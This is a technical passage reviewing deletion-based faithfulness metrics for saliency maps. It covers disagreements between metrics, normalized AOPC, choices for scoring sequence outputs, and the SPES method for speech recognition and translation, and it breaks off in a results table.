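If several metrics measure faithfulness, they should mostly agree about which maps are best. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this on 10,000 small photographs and one network. They compared four kinds of saliency maps and an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Their main metric was AOPC, which nearly mirrors the deletion score. They removed up to 100 pixels from each image, about a tenth of the total.

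Gradient times input came first when the fill was the average colour, while random colours favoured SHAP, a method based on averaging a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. When Tomsett and colleagues removed the *least* important pixels first, where a small drop is good, the ranking reversed. The edge detector and a propagation method called deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient times input came last. They suggest that this is because maps resembling edge drawings give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting over a patch of plain sky removes little that the network could have used.

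They also checked whether the ranking of methods stays the same from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0, and people often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any metric was 0.48, and that included the edge detector, which made agreement easier by usually coming last. Without it the highest was 0.37.

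Averages over thousands of images can still be useful despite this. The averages in this study had very narrow error margins, and a method can be better on average without being better on every image. But the problem is serious for someone deciding whether to trust the map for one particular scan or loan application. Tomsett and colleagues tested a single network, so they present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong.

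For SHAP, images whose score dropped a lot when the most important pixels were deleted first also tended to show a large drop when the least important were deleted first (correlation 0.77). A large drop indicates a good explanation in the first test but a bad one in the second, so the two tests tended to disagree about how well the same image was explained. Some images probably lose their score more easily than others, whatever the order of deletion.

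In a starker example from text, *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared four explanations of why a classifier labelled the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" positive. One metric counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the predicted class changes. On this metric, LIME ranked best and word omission, which scores each word by the effect of leaving it out, ranked worst. On sufficiency, which keeps only the top-ranked words, their positions were reversed.

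To decide which metric to trust, Chan and colleagues measured each one's *diagnosticity*, which is how often it rates an explanation from a real method as more faithful than a set of random scores. Guessing would give about 50%. Comprehensiveness, the closest of the six metrics to the deletion score, did best on BERT, a widely used language model. It averaged 76.7% over three datasets, so it still rated the random scores higher almost a quarter of the time. Sufficiency averaged 73.6%, and the count of words until the class changes averaged 67.6%.

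These percentages assume that explanations from real methods are more faithful than random ones. That seems reasonable for most sentences, but ROAR cast doubt on it for gradients on images.

### Searching for the best score

The deletion score needs only the model, the input and an order of removal, so anyone can search for the order with the best score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why people design explanation methods at all if the metric measures quality. They optimise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency using beam search, which builds a ranking word by word and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

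On film reviews averaging 19 words, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740. LIME, the best of the five existing methods, reached 0.682, and random scores reached 0.218. The search was slightly faster than LIME. A search that kept only one partial ranking at a time reached 0.717 in less than a tenth of LIME's time.

The obvious worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise it directly. The search might find words whose removal happens to confuse the model. Zhou and Shah tested this in three ways:

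- They scored the explanations on four other metrics. The search came first on one and was competitive on two more. (On the fourth, random scores did best, and they conclude that this metric is flawed.)
- They shuffled the rankings with random noise, which should ruin an explanation that depends on lucky combinations. The search lost quality slightly faster than the other methods on two metrics, but stayed ahead.
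- They gave the training reviews random labels and planted words or sentences that matched the label, so that a model could only succeed by using the planted text. They then checked how much of it each explanation ranked at the top.

The third test is the most informative, because the first two still measure the effect of removing words. The search, LIME and word omission all found every planted single word. When only positive reviews contained a planted sentence, the search found 92% of it and LIME 84%. When reviews of both classes contained one, LIME found 72% and the search 67%.

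Optimising the metric didn't produce nonsense, but the search, which led clearly on comprehensiveness, had mixed results on planted text. Plain gradients were the worst real method on comprehensiveness, at 0.327, yet they found 70% of the planted sentences in the two-class case, more than the search did. A difference in a removal score is therefore weak evidence that one method is better at finding what the model uses. The search is also much harder for photographs, which have tens of thousands of pixels to order.

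Chowdhury, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2024), in *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation Metrics Trustworthy?*, challenge the deletion score with saliency maps that people can't interpret. Their method, SHAPE, produces blotches scattered over the picture, and they present it as an adversarial explanation that gets misleadingly good scores. On ResNet101, a deeper version of ResNet50, its deletion score is 0.088, compared with 0.150 for RISE and 0.174 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). On ResNet50 and VGG16, it scores better than Grad-CAM but slightly worse than RISE. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that evaluation needs human judgement.

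An unreadable map can still be faithful, though. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and a test that penalized maps for being hard to read would measure plausibility.

SHAPE is also much closer to RISE than the word "adversarial" suggests. RISE scores a pixel by the average class probability over the masks that show it. SHAPE scores it by the average fall in probability over the masks that hide it. Let $q$ be the chance that a mask shows a given pixel, $\bar f$ the average probability over all masks, $f(I)$ the probability for the intact image and $R(\lambda)$ the RISE score of pixel $\lambda$. The average over the masks that hide the pixel must then be $(\bar f-qR(\lambda))/(1-q)$, so the SHAPE score is

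$$N(\lambda)=f(I)-\frac{\bar f-q\,R(\lambda)}{1-q}.$$

Only $R(\lambda)$ varies between pixels here, so with the same masks, and enough of them, the two methods would rank the pixels in the same order and get the same deletion score. The differences between their maps presumably come from the mask settings or from chance. Chowdhury and colleagues used 6,000 masks, each showing only about a tenth of the picture, so chance could well play a large part.

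The blotches beat Grad-CAM, which is alarming if they are mostly noise, but the score may be working as intended if they are a real signal. Deletion scores for randomly placed blotches would help distinguish these possibilities, but the published table doesn't include any.

### Comparing different models

Some researchers use removal scores to claim that one *model* is easier to explain faithfully than another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, found eleven studies in leading venues that compare AOPC across models, and they show with two tiny models why this fails:

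$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4,\qquad f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4.$$

$f_1$ and $f_2$ both output 1 when all four features are 1, and the perfect explanation for each is its list of weights. If we remove features from $f_1$ in the correct order, the output drops by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, for an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the one for $f_2$ gets a better score because $f_2$ depends mostly on one feature.

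The score also depends on how the model combines features. Removing one of two features lowers the output if the model needs both for a high output, but not if either is enough. For two four-feature models that differ only in this respect, the best possible AOPC is 0.925 when both features are needed and 0.6 when either is enough.

The same happens with real classifiers. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removal on short restaurant and business reviews. The best achievable AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They therefore rescale each score between the worst and best that any order could achieve:

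$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

For longer texts, they estimate the two limits with a beam search like Zhou and Shah's. The search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a fast graphics processor.

Rescaling often changed which model looked more faithful but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a model. On long reviews from the same site, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness before and after rescaling was 0.87 for models and 0.97 for methods. On a set of news articles, it was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. This objection therefore mostly does not apply when the deletion score is used as designed, to compare several maps for one model.

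The rescaled scores still depend on how the model's output changes when text is damaged. $\text{AOPC}_{\max}$ comes from the deletion order that causes the largest average drop the search can find, and part of that drop may be unrelated to the evidence in the intact text.

Starting confidence also affects the area, which matters even for a single model, such as a pedestrian detector that is less confident at night than by day. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) sorts detections into bins of similar starting confidence and compares day with night only within each bin. Dividing each curve by its starting value would be simpler, but the result becomes unstable when that value is low.

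### Making removal less strange

Most repairs try to make the damaged input resemble a normal one. Covert and colleagues argue that the principled way to remove a feature is to average the model's output over the values that feature could plausibly take, given the remaining features. They prove that this is the only approach consistent with the standard rules of probability. Nobody can compute this average exactly for photographs, though ROAD's fill from neighbouring pixels is a partial approximation.

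A realistic fill can also put back what the researcher wanted to remove. If a strip of grass is missing from the middle of a meadow, the most plausible fill is more grass, so the probability of "cow" hardly changes even if the classifier relies entirely on grass. Petsiuk and colleagues rejected blur for deletion for a similar reason.

Another approach is to change the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes RoBERTa on inputs with masked words, so that missing words are no longer unfamiliar to it. This didn't reduce performance on any of 16 datasets. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to reduce the effect of unfamiliar inputs, and reports better assessments than earlier metrics on several kinds of data. Both need much less compute than ROAR, which trains new networks for every saliency method and every level of removal.

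Fine-tuning works best before the model goes into use, because the tested model is then the one people rely on. If a researcher fine-tunes only a copy, a milder form of the objection to ROAR applies, because the copy may use different evidence from the original.

A third idea is to remove features only partly. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) takes the list of numbers that represents each word in a language model and sets a random share of them to zero, in proportion to the word's saliency. A word with a score of 0.8, for example, loses about 80% of its numbers. This damages the text less abruptly than removing whole words, and it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order.

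In their experiments, soft masking raised diagnosticity from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. These values are low, since coin flips would give 0.5. Ties may be part of the reason, because the formulas set negative drops to zero and a tie doesn't count as a win. Unlike ordinary deletion, soft masking removes an amount that depends on the general level of the scores, so a map that gives every word 0.9 erases almost the whole text. Comparing two methods this way therefore requires putting their scores on a common scale.

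None of these repairs has replaced the original test, and researchers now tend to report several tests together. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds ROAD because the shape of the removed region can leak information in ordinary deletion and insertion. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports ROAD next to deletion with an average-colour fill. However, it computes its "deletion score" by removing the *least* relevant pixels first and stopping at 90%, so a high area under the curve is good, whereas a low area is good in the original test.

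## What must change when the output is a sequence

For a classifier, the deletion score needs one saliency map and one number per step. A model that writes a sentence has a map and a probability for every token, and it may write a different sentence after every deletion. Anyone who wants a deletion score for such a model has to decide:

1. how to turn the token maps into one ranking of the input features
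2. whether to keep the original output or let the model write again
3. what to plot
4. which tokens to count
5. which direction is good, and what the best and worst possible areas are
6. whether to compute a curve for each example or one for the whole test set

These choices can change a score fourfold, as in this invented example. A vision-language model, which writes text about pictures, captions a photograph "man riding horse". The photograph's four patches show the man, the saddle, the horse and the sky.

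### One ranking from many maps

The usual approach is to average the token maps, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does for methods that produce scores at every generation step. Taking the maximum instead can give a different order, because it favours features that matter a lot to one token over features that matter a little to many. Suppose the man's patch scores 0.9 for "man" and 0 for the other two words, while the horse's patch scores 0.5 for all three. The mean ranks the horse's patch first, at 0.5 against 0.3, but the maximum ranks the man's patch first, at 0.9 against 0.5.

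Both depend on the scale of the maps. If the scores for "man" happen to be ten times as large as those for the other words, the averaged map is little more than the map for "man". Fucci and colleagues therefore standardise each token's map before averaging. They replace each score $s_i$ with

$$z_i=\frac{s_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores. On 130 recordings, this raised the deletion area from 89.47 to 92.04, averaged over 30 settings of their method. (They plotted word error rate, so higher is better.) The gain depended heavily on the settings. Standardising helped whenever they masked half or more of the spectrogram at a time, by up to 10 points, but it did slight harm in nine of the ten settings in which they masked 30%.

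One drawback of dividing by $\sigma$ is that it amplifies noise when a token hardly depends on the input. The token's map is then nearly flat, so its $\sigma$ is tiny, and the division makes its noise as large as the signal in the other maps. This probably affects punctuation, since Fucci and colleagues found that the maps of the audio for punctuation were scattered.

Each token's map may also give scores to the text the model has already generated, which the deletion test doesn't remove. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages the token maps of each method it compares, discards the scores on generated tokens and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Rescaling doesn't affect the deletion score, but discarding is more of a problem because generated tokens can receive most of the map's total score. In a retrieval test with the language model Qwen3-8B, the generated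 tokens' share rose from about 80% to over 90% when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. The share of relevant input tokens ranked in the top tenth fell from 26% to 9%.

A researcher can avoid combining maps by explaining one number for the whole output, such as its log-probability. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this and gets a single score for each input token.

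Another option is to test each word separately. In an earlier speech test described by Fucci and colleagues, Trinh and Mandel added noise to the features that mattered for one word and checked that this word changed while the others stayed the same. Fucci and colleagues object that in an autoregressive model the other words may legitimately change, because they depend on the word that changed.

### Keeping the sentence or writing a new one

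In *fixed-output scoring*, the researcher feeds the original output back to the model after each deletion and reads off its probability. Let $X^{(k)}$ be the input after $k$ deletions and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ the original output. The test records, for each token,

$$p_t^{(k)}=P(y_t\mid X^{(k)},y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

This is also called teacher forcing, a term from training. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that in translation, the decoder gets the correct target sentence as input during training, instead of its own predictions. In a deletion test, the decoder gets the sentence the model originally wrote, whether or not it is correct.

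In *regenerated-output scoring*, the model writes a new output for $X^{(k)}$, and the researcher compares it with a reference or with the original output. This is slower than scoring a fixed output, because the model generates the new text token by token, while a single run gives all the probabilities of a fixed output. But it also works for models that return only text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses the log-probability of the original output when probabilities are available, and the similarity of the new text to the original when they are not.

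Suppose a map ranks the patches of the photograph in the order man, saddle, horse, sky. The table shows what happens as they go.

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "man" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "riding" after "man" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "horse" after "man riding" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean of the three | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
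| Product of the three | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.045 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Share of words right in a new caption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The area under the curve is 0.53 for the mean and 0.13 for the product. For the last row, suppose that without the man the model writes "saddled pony grazing", and that its later captions also contain no correct words. The area for word accuracy is then 0.125, the lowest possible with four steps. All three cases use the same model, map and deletions.

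The mean stays high because the fed-back text supplies information that was deleted from the input. A picture of a riderless, saddled horse gives little support for the word "riding", but the preceding word "man" makes it more likely. Even with a blank picture, "horse" keeps a probability of 0.5 because few words are likely after "man riding". We can call this the *prefix effect*. Only the first token depends on the input alone.

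Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) report a real case in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*. They asked LLaVA-1.5 who had painted a picture, and it answered that the painting "was created by Leonardo da Vinci". When they blurred the picture completely, it named Vincent van Gogh instead. But when they fed back the original answer with the blurred picture, the tokens "ardo", "da", "V" and "inci" kept roughly the same probabilities, so the model didn't need the picture to complete the name after "Leon".

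*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a vision-language model draws on nearby text and on the image. It assigns 58% of a generated token's direct credit to the 20 tokens before it, and only 0.7% of the answer's direct credit to the image. Counting indirect routes, in which the image influences a word of the reasoning and that word influences the answer, raises the image's share to 8.5%. These are attribution scores, not measured effects of deletion, but they suggest that holding the text fixed blocks most of the image's influence on the answer.

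Regenerated output has the opposite weakness, because an early change can alter everything after it. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) describes this in image captioning, where one wrong word joins the prefix and may distort the probabilities of all later words. In the invented example, accuracy is already zero after the first deletion, even though the horse and saddle are still visible. It can't fall further, so every map that ranks the man first would get 0.125, however it ranked the rest.

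A correct paraphrase also counts as an error. "Rider on horseback" describes the intact photograph well but shares no word with "man riding horse". If the two captions were almost equally likely at first, removing a patch of sky might make the model switch from one to the other, and the sky would seem very important.

But regeneration can also make an effect look smaller, because the model can recover as it continues writing. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) replaced single steps in a model's written reasoning with irrelevant facts and measured the drop in the log-probability of the original answer, once with the later steps kept and once with new ones. For Qwen3-4B on school mathematics problems, the average drop was 0.30 with the later steps kept and 0.59 with new ones. New steps gave the larger drop in seven of nine combinations of baseline model and dataset, often by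 a small margin. But for Mistral-7B on a different set of arithmetic problems, the drop was 2.05 with the old steps and 1.04 with new ones.

This experiment changed reasoning steps rather than input features, so it is only indirect evidence about deletion. It suggests that fixed-output scoring usually understates how much a change matters, though not reliably enough for a simple correction. Regeneration shows what the model would write from the damaged input, while fixed-output scoring shows how well that input still supports each word of the output, given the words before it.

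### What to plot

With a fixed output, the researcher has to combine $n$ token probabilities into one number. Four ways of doing so give these results for the invented example:

| Quantity | Formula | Intact picture | Blank picture | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | $\frac1n\sum_t p_t$ | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_t p_t\right)^{1/n}$ | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
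| Joint probability | $\prod_t p_t$ | 0.73 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| Summed log-probability | $\sum_t\ln p_t$ | −0.32 | −3.69 | −2.83 |

Pan and colleagues use the joint probability, Yuan and colleagues the geometric mean, and Liang and colleagues the summed log-probability, which they rescale afterwards.

The joint probability of a long output is tiny even before any deletion, so the area under the deletion curve is close to zero for every saliency map. The geometric mean and logarithms both avoid this, but logarithms give a lot of weight to tokens that are already improbable. A fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 counts as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.009.

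The feature a good map should rank first can depend on whether the sequence is scored by the mean or the product of its token probabilities. Suppose that removing patch A lowers one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1, while removing patch B lowers two tokens' probabilities from 0.9 to 0.45 each. Removing B lowers the mean more, because the probabilities fall by 0.9 in total rather than 0.8. Removing A lowers the product more, because it divides the product by nine rather than four.

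Ideally, the map explains the same quantity that the curve plots. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) computed gradient-based rankings of prompt tokens for the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same output token. The rank correlations between these rankings ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. A map made for the logit may therefore do badly on a curve of probabilities even if it explains the logit well.

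If the model writes a new output, the researcher has to choose what to compare it with. Comparing it with a human reference measures quality, which isn't quite the same as dependence on the input. Suppose the model had captioned the photograph "man riding donkey" because of a misleading saddle. Removing the saddle might correct the caption, so the error rate would fall even though the map correctly ranked the saddle first. Comparing the new caption with the model's original one would capture the change without a human reference.

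Comparing exact words penalises paraphrases in either case. One way round this is to compare meanings. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses a second model to judge whether the new text entails the original sentence. With $z_{\text{ent}}$ and $z_{\text{con}}$ for that model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction, the result is

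$$\frac{\exp(z_{\text{ent}})}{\exp(z_{\text{ent}})+\exp(z_{\text{con}})}.$$

"Rider on horseback" should do well on this measure. But the second model can make its own mistakes, and the formula leaves out that model's third label, "neutral". A new text on an unrelated topic neither entails nor contradicts the original, so its score may be close to arbitrary.

### Which tokens to count

In the invented example, the area is 0.20 for "man", 0.65 for "riding" and 0.75 for "horse". Their mean is 0.53 because "riding" and "horse", which the prefix makes much easier to predict, outweigh "man", which has no such help.

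Xing and colleagues count only the tokens that depend on the picture. For each token of the answer, they compare its probability with the original image $I$ and with a fully blurred image $\tilde I$:

$$\text{LLR}_t=\log P(y_t\mid I,y_{<t})-\log P(y_t\mid\tilde I,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$ (and the question is part of the input throughout). They keep the tokens for which this difference exceeds a threshold. If we use the blank picture in place of the blurred one, the value is 2.2 for "man" and 0.59 for each of the other words, so a threshold of 1 would keep only "man".

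However, they always exclude the first token because it often determines the sentence's structure rather than its content. That makes sense for an answer that starts with "Yes" or "The", but in a caption this short, it would remove the only token that passes the threshold.

In the experiments, the selection made a modest difference. Compared with using the joint probability of the whole sentence, it improved the deletion score from 0.403 to 0.366 on one set of questions. On the other two sets, the scores changed by less than 0.01, and one of them got worse.

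The choice matters more for models that reason before they answer. If the researcher feeds back the reasoning and scores only the final answer, this prefix may almost entirely determine the score, because the reasoning often already states the answer. Pan and colleagues, like Liang and colleagues, avoid this problem by scoring the reasoning and the answer together, but hundreds of reasoning tokens can then outweigh the few in the answer. Swaroop and colleagues' procedure suggests a compromise in which the model writes new reasoning and the researcher then measures the probability of the model's original answer.

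Text scores involve a similar but implicit choice. Word error rate gives "not" the same weight as "the", so dropping a negation raises the error rate by the same amount as dropping an article.

### Direction and range

A low area under the deletion curve is good when the curve plots probability or BLEU, but a high area is good when it plots word error rate. A high area is also good in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which applies deletion to classification and plots the probability that the predicted class flips. Readers can therefore learn little from a "deletion score" without knowing what the researcher plotted.

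The possible range also varies. All maps share the same starting value $h_0$ and final value $h_K$, where $K$ is the number of steps. If low is good and the curve stays between these values, the best and worst possible areas are

$$h_K+\frac{h_0-h_K}{2K}\qquad\text{and}\qquad h_0-\frac{h_0-h_K}{2K}.$$

In the example, the mean probability can range from 0.43 to 0.83, so 0.53 is a fairly good score. The joint probability can range from 0.11 to 0.64, so 0.13 is nearly perfect. Word accuracy can range from 0.125 to 0.875.

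Real systems also differ in how far their scores can move. Fucci and colleagues' speech recogniser has a word error rate of 10.8 on intact recordings, and they cap the rate at 100, so its deletion area can vary by almost 90 points. Their German translation system starts at a BLEU of 30.7, so its area can vary by only roughly 30 points. A five-point lead is therefore much more impressive for translation than for speech recognition.

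Measures based on meaning can have a narrow range. *BERTScore* (2019), which compares texts by the similarity of their words' vector representations, rarely scores even unrelated sentences near zero. Its developers therefore estimate the average score $b$ of random sentence pairs and rescale each score $R$ to $(R-b)/(1-b)$.

Researchers often rescale deletion curves in a similar way, so that each runs from 1 for the intact input to 0 for the empty one:

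$$\hat h_k=\frac{h_k-h_K}{h_0-h_K}.$$

For the summed log-probability in the example, this turns an area of −2.83 into 0.26. Liang and colleagues also clip values to the range from 0 to 1 and replace each value with the lowest one so far, so the curve never rises. This removes noise but also hides real recoveries, such as when a deletion removes evidence *against* the original output.

Rescaling is unreliable when the output hardly depends on the input, because $h_0-h_K$ is then close to zero and dividing by it greatly magnifies tiny fluctuations. Xing and colleagues kept only questions for which the image clearly affected the answers of all the models they tested. This left 35%, 47% and 34% of the questions in three collections. The filter is reasonable, since a saliency map of the image can't explain much about an answer that doesn't depend on the image, but the resulting scores cover only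 a minority of the questions.

### One curve per example or one for the whole test set

The *Deletion* metric in Interpreto, a software tool for testing explanations of text models, computes the area under the deletion curve for each input-target pair and averages the areas. Fucci and colleagues instead score the entire test set after each deletion step, which gives a single curve.

For token probabilities, the average of the areas under the individual curves equals the area under the average curve, as long as all examples use the same steps. If the curves are rescaled, however, the order of rescaling and averaging matters. Rescaling each curve before averaging gives every example equal weight, while rescaling the average curve gives more weight to examples with a large drop.

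Word error rate also depends on whether we average by example or pool the words. Suppose one recording has 20 words and the transcript gets 10 of them wrong, while another has two words, both wrong. The average of the two error rates is 75%, but pooling the words gives 12 errors in 22, or 55%. Averaging by example lets short sentences dominate, while pooling gives more weight to long ones.

The case for scoring the whole set is stronger with BLEU, which is very unstable on single sentences. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) computes BLEU for individual sentence pairs, but has to smooth the n-gram counts to do so.

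A pooled curve doesn't show whether a map's lead comes from most of the sentences or from a few. A researcher who saves the regenerated texts can check this by recomputing the curve on random samples of the test sentences, without running the model again.

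## Speech recognition and translation: scoring the regenerated sentence

The word-level noise test from the previous section comes from *Large scale evaluation of importance maps in automatic speech recognition* (Trinh and Mandel, 2020). Fucci and colleagues replaced it with a test that scores the whole new sentence the model generates after each deletion.

### One word at a time

Trinh and Mandel use maps that mark each cell of the spectrogram as important or unimportant for a word $w$. They give the recogniser two noisy versions of the recording. In one, white noise covers everything except the important cells, so the recogniser should get $w$ right and the other words wrong. In the other, noise covers only the important cells, so it should get $w$ wrong and the other words right.

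Let $a_w$ be the accuracy on $w$ and $a_o$ the average accuracy on the other words when only the important cells are audible. Let $a'_w$ and $a'_o$ be the same accuracies when only those cells are noisy, and $e$ the share of the recording's energy that they contain. The score is then roughly

$$\frac{a_w-a_o}{e}+\frac{a'_o-a'_w}{e},$$

and higher is better. (The exact formula has two slightly different values of $e$, because the noise fades in gradually at the edges.)

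Dividing by $e$ rewards small maps, perhaps too much. If no other word survives when only the important cells are audible, a map that has 2% of the energy and preserves $w$ one time in ten scores 5 on the first term, while a map that has 50% of the energy and always preserves $w$ scores only 2.

Trinh and Mandel used Kaldi, a speech recognition toolkit, and 100 sentences from recorded meetings that it transcribed perfectly without added noise. They compared two kinds of maps. The first used *bubble noise*, which hides a recording under noise except in randomly placed ovals. They made 1,000 such versions of each recording and marked a cell as important to a word if the recogniser tended to get the word right when that cell was audible. The second marked the loud cells within the word's time span.

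Bubble-noise maps scored 6.5 at their best threshold, and loudness maps scored 4.7. When noise covered the least important 89% of the energy, the recogniser still identified the word 29% of the time with bubble-noise maps and 22% with loudness maps. For the word "actually", a bubble-noise map marked only cells between 400 and 3,200 Hz, where the clean recording had little energy. The recogniser still identified the word from those cells, which a loudness map would tend to miss.

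This test is hard to interpret when the recogniser is autoregressive. Suppose a speaker says "the cow ate the grass" and noise covers "cow". The recogniser might output "the car" and then, with "car" as context, transcribe "ate" as "at". Both errors come from the missing sound of "cow", which the map located correctly, but the second error lowers $a'_o$ and therefore the map's score.

Errors are harder to interpret in the version where only one word is audible. If there is only noise before "grass", the recogniser must invent the beginning of the sentence or skip it, and its output becomes the context for "grass". If it then gets "grass" wrong, we can't tell whether the map missed important cells or the invented context caused the error.

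Trinh and Mandel write that their test also suits sequence-to-sequence models, but Fucci and colleagues disagree. The Kaldi recogniser's n-gram language model already made each word's score depend on the few words before it. But an autoregressive decoder uses everything it has written so far, so an error can spread much further.

Word-level tests can be less strict. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (2026) edits the sound of one word and compares the effect on that word with the effect on an untouched word from the same recording. The edit only has to affect its own word more than the other, so some effect on the other word is acceptable. A separate check tests whether the edited word still appears when the model freely transcribes the edited audio.

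### How SPES makes a map for each token

Fucci and colleagues call their method SPES, for "spectrogram perturbation for explainable speech-to-text generation". Like RISE, it hides random parts of the input many times and measures the effect.

SPES hides small patches of the spectrogram. It creates them with SLIC, an image-processing algorithm that groups neighbouring cells with similar energy, so the patches follow the outlines of acoustic structures such as formants, the bands of resonant frequencies that distinguish vowels. SPES divides each spectrogram in three ways, into 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of sound. Each second contains 8,000 cells, so patches average about 13 to 20 cells.

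The number of patches stops growing after 7.5 seconds of audio for recognition and 5 seconds for translation. More patches require more masks for reliable estimates, and computing time already grows with the square of a recording's length. Without this ceiling, maps for recordings longer than 30 seconds scored 7.49 points worse on the deletion metric than maps with a fixed number of patches.

To explain one token, SPES works as follows:

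1. Hide each patch with probability 0.5 by setting its cells to zero.
2. Feed the masked spectrogram to the model, along with the tokens it originally wrote before this one.
3. Measure how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from the original ones.
4. Repeat this for 20,000 random masks, and give each cell the average effect of the masks that hid it.

The measure in step 3 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $P(v)$ for the original probability of a vocabulary item $v$ and $P'(v)$ for its probability after masking, it is

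$$r=\sum_v P(v)\ln\frac{P(v)}{P'(v)}.$$

This is zero if the mask changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. Write $r_i$ for the divergence under the $i$-th mask, and let $M_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if that mask shows cell $\lambda$ and 0 if it hides it. The saliency of the cell is then

$$S(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,(1-M_i(\lambda))}{\sum_i(1-M_i(\lambda))}.$$

SHAPE uses the same kind of average for photographs.

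The map of the earlier text comes from another 2,000 masks, each of which sets the vectors of randomly chosen tokens to zero. Fucci and colleagues also tried masking the spectrogram and the text together, but this made the spectrogram maps much worse. For recognition, the average deletion score was 72.08 instead of 94.47 (higher is better). They suggest that there are so few earlier tokens that each one is masked very often, which blurs the spectrogram map.

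For the question "So what was the next step?", the maps for the German words "war", "nächste" and "Schritt" highlight much the same sounds as the maps for the English words "was", "next" and "step". During transcription, the highlighted region moves forward through the recording from token to token. It moves less steadily during translation because German reverses the order of "so" and "what" here.

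The maps also make sense phonetically. For "so", saliency is high above 4,000 Hz, where the hiss of the "s" is, and for "no" it has a peak around 300 Hz, where the low murmur of the "n" is. This makes the maps plausible, but testing their faithfulness requires removing the salient cells and checking what the model outputs.

### From token maps to an area

The deletion metric that Fucci and colleagues use has five steps:

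1. Standardise each token's map of the sound and average these maps into one map for the sentence.
2. Set the 5% of cells with the highest scores to zero.
3. Let the model write a new transcript or translation.
4. Do this for every recording in the test set, and compute a single WER or BLEU for all the new outputs against the human references.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the top 10%, 15% and so on, then take the area under the curve.

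Since damage raises WER and lowers BLEU, a faithful map has a *large* area in speech recognition and a *small* one in translation.

A pooled score depends on whether WER is capped at 100 for each recording or for the whole test set. Suppose a test set has 100 recordings of 20 words each, and the model adds 200 invented words to each of ten transcripts. That makes at least 2,000 errors against 2,000 reference words, so with a cap on the whole set, the pooled WER is 100% even if the other 90 transcripts are perfect. If the cap applied to each recording, those ten would contribute 200 errors in total, and the WER would be 10%. Fucci and colleagues write only that they cap the scores at 100, which fits either procedure.

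Scoring against human references also makes the translation score less sensitive. The German system has a BLEU of 30.7 on intact recordings, so much of its wording already differs from the reference. The maps explain those words too, but losing them hardly changes BLEU. Comparing each new translation with the model's original one would start the curve at 100 and count every word the model wrote.

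### Results on TED talks

Fucci and colleagues tested SPES on MuST-C, a collection of TED talks with transcripts and translations. They trained one model to recognize English speech and two to translate it into German and Spanish. All three did better on the intact recordings than SeamlessM4T, a widely used speech model from Meta. The recognition model, for example, had a WER of 10.8, compared with 15.8 for SeamlessM4T.

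The SPES paper compares its method with two others. The first, single-cell masking, hides individual cells at random but otherwise works much like SPES and uses the same number of masks. The second is bubble noise, to which the paper adds the KL divergence and maps of the earlier text.

| Method | Recognition (higher is better) | German translation (lower is better) | Spanish translation (lower is better) |
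|---|---|---|---|
| SPES | 92.54 | 2.34 | 2.45 |
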